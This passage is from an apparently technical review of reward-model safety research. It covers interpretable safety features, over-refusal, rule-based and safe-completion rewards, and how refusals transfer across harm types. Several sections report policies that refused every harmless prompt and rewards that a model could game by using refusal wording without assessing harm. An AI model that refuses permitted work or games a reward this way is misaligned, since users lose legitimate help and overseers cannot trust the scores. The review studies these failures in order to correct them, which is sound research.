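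The researchers used activation patching to test whether the shared neurons carry information that both objectives require, or whether each objective requires different activations from them. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness-only model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell, then did the same with the harmlessness-only model. They scored each test +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

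| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| On one list only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On the harmlessness tests, the two sources usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, which supports the idea that they conflict within the shared neurons. The conflict was most consistent on RewardBench 2's safety questions, where the shared neurons' average was −1.00. The helpfulness tests showed hardly any conflict. The conflict also doesn't explain why the mixed models failed on dangerous requests, where the shared neurons' average was 0.00.

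These experiments identify a possible mechanism in small networks trained on one dataset with an unusually sharp split between its two kinds of label. A dataset with helpful answers to alarming but harmless prompts might produce much less conflict. Ablation also affects GPT-2 large so little that the method may not find the important neurons in every network.

### Safety features in a reward model

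Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert a hidden state into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Because each feature is active on few inputs, people can often describe what activates it.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this method to safety. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, another safety dataset. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from three-quarters of the way through each network. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, at most 64 of which are active at once.

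To find the features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen answers, $h_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the features with the most strongly positive or negative scores from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points.

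The top-ranked feature covers harmful, explicit and discriminatory material, so it spans several harm types. Its score of 0.59 means that it is more active in the chosen answers, perhaps because safe answers name the harm in order to reject it. If so, a developer couldn't tell from the feature's topic alone whether an answer is safe.

Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to select training pairs. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the safe features were active in the chosen answer than in the rejected one, with unsafe features counting against an answer. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. For comparison, they reversed pairs chosen at random and pairs chosen by the gap between the original model's scores. These are the results for the 1B model on RewardBench:

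| Labels reversed | Pairs chosen by | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | Chance | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.5% | Score gap | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.5% | Safety features | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | Chance | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% | Score gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% | Safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing about 500 of 102,000 labels lowered safety accuracy by nine points. Reversing 5 per cent lowered it by 20 points but barely reduced accuracy on chat, so the pairs selected using the features mainly affected safety. Removing the lowest-scoring 4 per cent of pairs raised safety accuracy by a smaller amount, from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent in the 3B model.

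This is strong evidence that the features track what a model learns from the safety data, but weaker evidence about how the original model computes its score, because the experiment trained a new model on changed data and didn't change any features in the original. RewardBench's overall safety score doesn't show whether the reversed labels affected every kind of harm equally.

The smaller Llama model in *SAFER* has a starting accuracy of 92.3 per cent on RewardBench's safety items, compared with about 73 per cent for the largest mixed SmolLM2 when its results are combined in the same way. The two models differ in both their starting network and their data, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But the Llama result shows that a one-billion-parameter model with a single score can handle refusals and harmless prompts better than the HH-RLHF experiments suggest.

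### A score made of readable features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers, converts the hidden state at the last token into features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x,y)$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. In the version based on Llama 3 8B, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them contribute to any one score. The researchers train the autoencoder on general text and freeze it, then train the remaining layers and the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss on Skywork's preference pairs. Nobody has to label separate objectives.

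The weights show directly how each feature affects the score, which a probe cannot show. GPT-4o described each feature based on passages that activate it. Feature 17289, which it described as harmful actions and advice, has a negative weight, so it lowers the score. The passages that activate this feature include encouragement to suicide, services for stealing credit card details, and advice on deleting evidence of hacking. These would fall under at least two BeaverTails harm types, self-harm and financial crime, but they share one feature and one weight. A developer who changed that weight to penalize hacking more would also increase the penalty on encouragement to suicide.

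Feature 13950, also with a negative weight, responds to derogatory and offensive language. This resembles the split between offensive and dangerous requests in the HH-RLHF experiments, but the split is imperfect, because one of the passages gives advice on living under false names. The descriptions can also overstate what a feature detects. Feature 60427 has a positive weight and the label "ethical considerations", but one of its passages only invites further questions, so the feature may respond partly to polite endings.

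Zhang and colleagues then selected the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to RewardBench 2's safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Since the reward is a weighted sum, changing a weight must change the score wherever its feature is active. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active, which seems to be mostly on safe answers. But the comparison group combines unsafe answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, so a shift confined to the unsafe answers could be hard to see.

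The largest SARM, a reward model with readable features, scored higher overall on RewardBench 2 than Skywork's ordinary single-score model (73.6 against 71.8), despite having fewer parameters (4.3 billion against 7.5 billion). It scored lower on safety (91.3 against 94.2). Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4 and the safety score to 88.9, so most of SARM's safety accuracy doesn't depend on interpretable features.

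### Probes for separate harm types

None of these studies trains a separate probe for each harm type. SAFER rates its features for safety as a whole, and MRMBench has one harmlessness label. The closest results come from two extra tasks, fairness and ethics, that Huo and colleagues added to MRMBench. They used GPT-4o to label PKU-SafeRLHF answers as fair or unfair and as ethical or unethical, and probed eight reward models for both.

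The probes' accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 82.3 per cent for fairness and from 69.5 to 76.3 per cent for ethics. In the training data, the most common label accounts for only 52 per cent of fairness examples and 58 per cent of ethics examples, so the probes probably found relevant information. But that information may not be specific to fairness or ethics. An answer that helps with a crime is both harmful and unethical, and a probe could label it correctly by detecting harm in general. The results also don't include a language model without reward training, so they don't show whether reward training added the information.

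Developers could probe for individual harms without collecting new labels, because PKU-SafeRLHF already marks which of its 19 harm types each answer involves. They would need balanced samples for rare harm types, so that a probe couldn't score well by never predicting the harm. They would also need to test each probe on the other harm types, since a privacy probe that flags malware equally well is detecting harm in general rather than privacy violations.

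## Does the reward favour safe answers or only refusals?

A reward model's score may not depend on harm at all. If most of the preferred answers to risky prompts in its training data are refusals, it can rank those refusals above the rejected answers by rewarding phrases such as "I can't help with that".

Suppose a reward gives 2 points for refusal wording when the prompt contains alarming words, gives up to 1 point for useful detail, and subtracts nothing for harm.

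| Request | Better answer | Worse answer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for malware | Refusal: 2 | Working malware: 1 | Correct |
| Asks how to kill a frozen process | Instructions: 1 | Refusal: 2 | Wrong |
| Sounds innocent, but a full answer is dangerous | General answer: 0.5 | Dangerous detail: 1 | Wrong |

The first row would look the same for slurs, fraud or self-harm. The reward would have perfect accuracy on every harm type in a benchmark of such pairs, even though it responds to none of them. A policy trained on this reward would refuse harmless requests that sound alarming and give dangerous details in response to harmful requests that sound innocent.

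### A policy that refused everything

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons, then trained a policy on it. The policy got a "perfect" safety score by refusing, which they had not intended, and it also refused every harmless prompt in their test set.

The policy refused everything because the reward model was trained on too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with a low-ranked refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety data made up just 1 per cent of the reward model's training set, this imbalance led the model to score refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list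 of about 50, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares two rewards for training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts only. The first reward was 1 if a safety classifier classified both the answer and the reasoning behind it as safe, and 0 otherwise. The second was a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. The table shows the results without step-by-step reasoning, on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts.

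| Reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusal | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The second reward ranks a refusal above an unsafe answer and below a safe, useful one. It nearly eliminated refusals, but the two judges disagree about how safe the result is, so some of the answers that replaced refusals may be harmful. The reward also penalises every refusal, even when the model should decline the request.

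The policy that refused almost everything scored about as well as the starting model on mathematics, coding and science questions, so tests of general ability can't reveal the shortcut.

### What paired tests can separate

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. The harmless prompts test whether a model refuses legitimate questions because of their "lexical similarity to dangerous inputs" (*RewardAnything*, 2025). The judging instructions in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) penalise any compliance on the unsafe prompts and unnecessary refusals on the harmless ones. A reward that always prefers refusals gets the unsafe prompts right and the harmless ones wrong, as the harmlessness-only GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models nearly did.

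The safety section of *RewardBench* (2024) also contains both kinds of prompt, but its overall score can hide an imbalance between them. For example, ENCORE's accuracy on harmless prompts with alarming words was much lower than its overall score.

The newer version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is less useful for this purpose because a reward model that always preferred refusals would score close to 100 per cent on its safety section. That section has 450 prompts, each with three answers that comply and one that declines, which is the correct answer. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

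| Model | Type | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 96.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 96.7% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 88.1% |

The judges may be worse at recognising harm, or they may be less inclined to reward a refusal. These scores don't show which. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one item where the benchmark rewards over-refusal. The user asks for a *Game of Thrones* script, the "correct" answer refuses on copyright grounds, and a "wrong" one offers an outline for fan fiction. The audit flagged only six safety items, so such errors have little effect on the totals. In another of the six, both answers give a recipe for Big Mac sauce, so the benchmark doesn't reward over-refusal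 everywhere.

High accuracy also seems to depend on wording. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of safety items and found nearly all the models fragile, more so on RewardBench 2 than on an older benchmark. Some developers don't rely on the reward model alone to discourage refusals. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in the table with one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the answer is a refusal.

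A more revealing comparison includes safe answers that are not refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested five reward models and GPT-4o on full compliance, direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, and partial compliance, which gives general information without usable specifics. In a separate study of 480 people, partial compliance reduced satisfaction and other positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Yet the reward models often scored partial compliance lowest of all the alternatives to full compliance.

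The reward models sometimes preferred compliance to refusal. For queries that looked harmless, most of them favoured full or partial compliance when the user gave a benign reason and refusals when the reason was malicious. For queries that looked harmful, QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked full compliance first whatever the reason, even though it scores 95.8 per cent on RewardBench 2's safety section. The scores therefore depend on the user's stated intent, but inconsistently, and are too low for answers that are both safe and informative.

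### Scoring the features of a refusal

Mu and colleagues proposed a different reward from the one that failed. Their Rule-Based Rewards (RBR) split a safety policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Some describe a refusal, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". Others describe compliance, judgemental language or disallowed content.

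The ideal combination depends on the category of the prompt. A request for criminal advice calls for a short, plain refusal. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get an empathetic reply that declines to give methods. A request to classify or summarise harmful text should get a full answer.

A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, and a few combinations of them, become features $\phi_i$, which the method adds to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

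$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The weights minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

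If the better answer scores 0.4 higher than the other, the loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the weights. Each type of response has at most 23 features, so fitting takes minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

During policy training, the rules apply to each answer the policy produces, so an over-refusal loses reward immediately, even if the preference data contained no similar one. Human reviewers judged the results in the first two columns of the table. The third column uses unsafe prompts from real conversations and an automatic moderation model, and the last uses XSTest's harmless prompts.

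| Policy trained on | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered | Safe, real unsafe prompts | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness and RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.9% | 99.5% |

RBR achieved most of the safety gain with few extra refusals. Its F1 score, which combines the first two columns, was 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human safety labels and 95.8 for helpfulness data alone. The lead over helpfulness data alone is small given the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, but the difference in the third column is much larger. In a smaller policy, adding the rules to the overcautious human-labelled reward model reduced over-refusals by 16 percentage points.

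Most of the propositions are about how an answer is given. Only "disallowed content" directly measures whether the answer is harmful, and it combines the policy's four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It also applies to harmless prompts, so it can penalise a dangerous answer to an innocent-sounding question if the grader notices the danger. The largest grader judged this proposition correctly 96.9 per cent of the time.

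When the grader is weak, refusing again becomes a shortcut to high reward. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33 per cent of comparisons on harmless prompts, but in only 5 per cent on prompts that called for a plain refusal. Policies trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests.

Later work still scores safety and compliance separately. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a sensitive but acceptable prompt earns 0.5 for safety and another 1.0 if it complies.

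### Rewarding the safest useful answer

RBR still starts by deciding whether a prompt calls for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this fails when intent is unclear. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when a user asked for the electrical specifications of a circuit to ignite a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the user asked for the same details in blunter words.

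Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. It begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering constructive alternatives. A bare refusal might get $h = 0.1$ and a constructive one $h = 0.6$. With $s = 1$ for both, the second earns six times as much reward, so the wording of a refusal is worth little by itself. Mild violations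 can still pay, however: an answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$ would beat the constructive refusal.

The safety score measures how well the answer follows a written policy for the prompt's category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. A developer can therefore check which categories have a policy and what each policy forbids. The score might still miss a harm from another category, such as a stranger's address in an answer to a question about fraud.

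OpenAI also rewrote the policy on illicit wrongdoing. It is now based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on a crime. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective methods, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known ones. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

#### The comparison with refusal training

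Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one for refusals and one for safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. An automatic grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

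| Intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use (unclear) | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points |
| Malicious | Similar | Up by more than 1 point out of 4 | Up 10 points |

The dual-use row is the most relevant to the shortcut, because these requests sound legitimate and a reward for refusal wording would miss the danger in a detailed answer. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less informative, because the grader gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals therefore gains a point or two automatically.

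The researchers also divided the prompts into illicit behaviour (67 per cent), hate (14), sensitive information (10) and erotic content (9). In the controlled pair, safe-completion training maintained or improved safety in most of these categories, with the clearest gains on dual-use illicit prompts and malicious hate prompts. Safety fell slightly on malicious illicit prompts, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in every category and for every kind of intent.

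The illicit category includes cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and ordinary crime, so gains in one could hide a decline in another. Yuan and colleagues did test biological risks separately, with 620 prompts. In the controlled pair, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about 0.5. Among the answers graded unsafe, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

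Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent. Between GPT-5 and o3, they judged 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe and 85 per cent of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3's in 32 per cent.

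This is good evidence that a model can become more useful without becoming less safe. It doesn't isolate the effect of the product $h \cdot s$, because the supervised examples changed along with the reward.

Other laboratories have taken a similar approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, already described a preference for answers that are both more helpful and within policy. The Qwen team's second reward, published two months after OpenAI's paper, also favours safe answers over refusals, but it caps both constructive and bare refusals at −5.

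### Prompts that combine two requests

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. They took a set of purely harmful prompts and sampled up to 64 answers to each. More than 30 per cent of the answers got the lowest helpfulness rating, and larger samples didn't improve the distribution. They conclude that a prompt with a single purpose limits what a model can learn about combining objectives.

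This conflict comes partly from the rating scale. The judge, like the BeaverTails annotators, had to ignore law and ethics when rating helpfulness, so a plain refusal was bound to score badly.

The MORA method uses a language model to merge a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one. In one example, the user wants to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed and also asks about a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. The ideal answer declines the first request and helps with the second. MORA writes four versions of each merged prompt and samples eight answers to each. It discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe, then keeps the remaining version with the largest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer. Those two answers become a preference pair for DPO.

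The researchers made 5,856 such examples and used them in place of ordinary safety data. When they trained Llama 3 for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time, the results were:

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MO-ODPO, an earlier method | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The reported average for MORA is 86.7, a gain of 4.6 points over the best alternative, but the two figures in its row average 87.8. With the objectives trained one after another and truthfulness added, MORA beat the strongest earlier method on Llama 3 by 12.4 points on harmlessness, 5.1 on helpfulness and 6.0 on truthfulness. The helpfulness win rate was 73.2 per cent when helpfulness was trained last and 64.4 per cent when harmlessness was trained last, so the two objectives still conflict.

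These results don't show that MORA avoids the refusal shortcut. The harmlessness test uses only AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, with Llama Guard as judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that Llama Guard correctly labels a refusal of a harmless prompt "safe" and so misses the over-refusal. The helpfulness test uses ordinary instructions, few of which are likely to sound dangerous. A policy that refused every dangerous-sounding prompt could therefore do well on both tests.

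A related gap in the preference pairs is that the rejected answer is always unsafe, so it can never be a refusal of the whole merged prompt. Mu and colleagues' first dataset also lacked examples of bad refusals. Among safe answers, MORA does favour useful partial ones. In one published example, the trained model declines to explain bomb-making but balances a chemical equation in the same reply. Testing on XSTest would show whether that selectivity extends to harmless requests with alarming words, and OpenAI's dual-use prompts would show whether the model detects danger in requests that sound innocent.

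## Do refusals hold for harm types that training covered thinly?

A policy can refuse most harmful requests overall and still comply with most requests of one harm type. Suppose violence makes up 20 per cent of the training pairs and animal abuse 1 per cent. If the trained policy gives harmful answers more often about animal abuse than about violence, thin coverage may be the cause. But requests about animal abuse may also be harder to recognise as harmful, or the starting model may have handled them worse.

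### What a clean test needs

To separate these causes, an experimenter can remove one harm type from the data and compare three models: the starting model, a model trained without that type, and a model trained on the same amount of data with it included. If $h$ is the share of requests of that type that get a harmful answer, the share of the improvement that survives without the relevant data is

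$$T = \frac{h_{\text{start}} - h_{\text{without}}}{h_{\text{start}} - h_{\text{with}}}$$

With rates of 90, 30 and 10 per cent, $T$ is 60/80, so three-quarters of the improvement carries over from other harm types. Removing a type takes some care because one request can belong to several types. For example, a threat to poison a colleague is harassment and also concerns a dangerous chemical.

The starting model matters because compliance can vary widely by harm type before any safety training. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a version of Mistral-Large tuned for helpfulness complied with 4.0 per cent of requests for harassment, 12.3 per cent for illegal acts and 72.3 per cent for misinformation. Because the harassment rate was already low, a low rate after safety training would be weak evidence that the training worked.

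The test also needs harmless requests, since a policy that refuses everything would appear to generalise perfectly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, that rewarded policies for refusing to explain the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which the researchers kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

### Harmful answers by share of training data

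Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how harmful answers vary with training coverage, though they did not remove any harm type. They used DPO on about 7,400 preference pairs to train versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose built-in refusals had been removed. They then tested the trained models on three public sets of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts by harm type and judged the answers.

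| Harm type | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard DPO | Harmful answers, staged curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
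| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All types below 5%** | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| **All types at 5% or more** | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Under standard DPO, the thinly covered types drew harmful answers nearly twice as often as the rest. Economic harm, which made up 3.4 per cent of the training prompts, drew them at almost four times the rate of physical harm, which made up 12.2 per cent. The well-covered group includes the "other" row. Without it, that group's rate would be about 14 per cent and the gap would be wider.

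Child sexual abuse is an exception to the pattern that harm types with less training data get more harmful answers. It had the least training data but got no harmful answers. The rank correlation between training share and harmful answers is only about −0.3 across the eleven named types, but about −0.8 without child sexual abuse. Severity may explain the exception. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested the separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harm, and found that they withstood attacks better in the more severe risk categories.

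This is a correlation, and the harm types differ in more than their coverage. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice have the highest rates of the named types, and requests for either can look like ordinary work. The breakdown gives no rates for the starting models, so some of these differences may predate training.

The reason training covered some harm types thinly may also be related to whether refusals hold for them. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe. Its instructions covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, but did not mention political campaigning or professional advice. The filter may have dropped many pairs on those two subjects because GPT-4o-mini judged both answers safe.

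Because DPO uses no separate reward model, these results don't show that a reward model trained on the same pairs would misjudge the same harm types.

### The staged curriculum

The last column of the table comes from the same data in a different order. For each training prompt, the starting model first writes its own answer $\hat{y}$. A small embedding model turns that answer and the two labelled ones into vectors, and the difficulty of the pair depends on the margin

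$$m = \cos(\hat{y}, y_c) - \cos(\hat{y}, y_r)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, $y_c$ is the safe answer and $y_r$ the unsafe one. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy.

Training runs from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. Within each stage, the pool of available pairs grows with the square root of the elapsed time, so half are available after a quarter of the stage's steps. At the end of a stage, the current policy replaces the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the next stage measures drift from that policy.

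Both parts of the method seem to help. On average across the three models and three test sets, the growing pool alone lowered the rate of harmful answers by 9.7 percentage points, and replacing the reference model with random order inside each stage lowered it by about 4.5 points. The full method lowered it by 13.6 points, from 23.5 to 9.9 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues stress that the rate of harmful answers fell most for the thinly covered types, by 22.2 points against 12.1 for the others. In proportion, the two falls are almost the same, at 75 and 73 per cent. The curriculum made the policies safer overall, but thinly covered types still drew harmful answers 1.7 times as often as the rest, compared with 1.8 times before.

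The policies achieved this without refusing everything. On XSTest's harmless prompts, over-refusal was at most 1.1 per cent with the curriculum and 1.6 per cent with standard DPO. These are overall rates, so they don't rule out over-refusal confined to one subject, such as financial advice.

### How much the safety labels cover

The number of pairs about a harm type can overstate how much a model can learn from them. Before training, Kumar and colleagues audited 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF:

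| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept (preferred safe, rejected unsafe) | 16.0% | 8.0% |

According to the paper's figures, at most 2.1 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 6.6 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs can have inverted labels, meaning that the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. In at least 80 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both answers were unsafe, and in at least 80 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs both were safe. For most pairs, these figures don't support the paper's description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted.

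The design of the datasets explains much of this. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators chose the safer of two answers even when both were harmful, and a large part of HH-RLHF compares helpfulness. A reward model can still learn from such pairs that one answer is worse than another, but the pairs don't contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. A policy trained on them with DPO may therefore learn to prefer a milder harmful answer to a severe one without learning to refuse. At PKU-SafeRLHF's average rate, a harm type with 500 pairs would have only 80 with a clear contrast between a safe answer and an unsafe one.

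The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 93 per cent of 200 policy answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had labelled an unsafe answer as safe, so the true share of safe rejected answers in HH-RLHF may be somewhat lower than measured.

A second experiment suggests that clean contrasts within pairs matter more than the number of pairs. The researchers built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in the main dataset, but from only 4,617 prompts. Llama 3 trained on these pairs with standard DPO gave harmful answers 72.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 22.2 per cent after training on the smaller, cleaned dataset and about 92 per cent with no safety training.

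### Removing a harm type from the data

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closer to testing this cleanly. They took a Mistral 7B model tuned only to be helpful and trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. In the broad version, the safety examples covered many harm types, while in each narrow version they covered only one, either harassment or illegal acts. The amount of safety data was the same in every version.

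The researchers removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, then tested the models on chemical and biological requests. For the misinformation test, they removed any example of an illegal act that also involved misinformation. A language model produced the safe answers by revising harmful ones according to a written constitution. The researchers repeated the experiment with four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on obedience to humans. The table shows the average results across the four.

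| Harm type left out | Training data | Harmful, starting model | Harmful, trained on all types | Harmful, trained without it | Improvement that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Harassment only | 97.6% | 10.1% | 39.3% | 67% |
| Misinformation | Illegal acts only | 90.7% | 9.1% | 20.5% | 86% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the harm type left out of training, but the models still gave two to four times as many harmful answers about it as the broadly trained ones did. The rate also depended on the constitution, ranging from 13.3 to 28.9 per cent for misinformation when training included no relevant data.

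Refusals also seem to hold better when the training data more closely resembles the missing harm. Models trained on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 9.0 per cent of the chemical and biological requests, slightly fewer than the broadly trained models. This isn't a held-out result, because the filter for illegal acts removed misinformation but not weapons. Still, training on 500 examples about harassment left a large gap, while training on the same number about crime did not. The single-score reward models in the HH-RLHF experiments likewise handled offensive requests much better than dangerous ones.

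These models learned from example answers, not from preference pairs or a reward model. The harm tests come from HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so a general tendency to refuse could explain part of the apparent transfer.

### Direct harm and bias in a vision-language model

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment that also includes harmless requests. Vision-language models read images as well as text, and some can reply by marking a location in the image with a point or a box. The researchers put the same harmful question in two forms, one asking for a written answer and the other for a location. For example, one question asks which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing.

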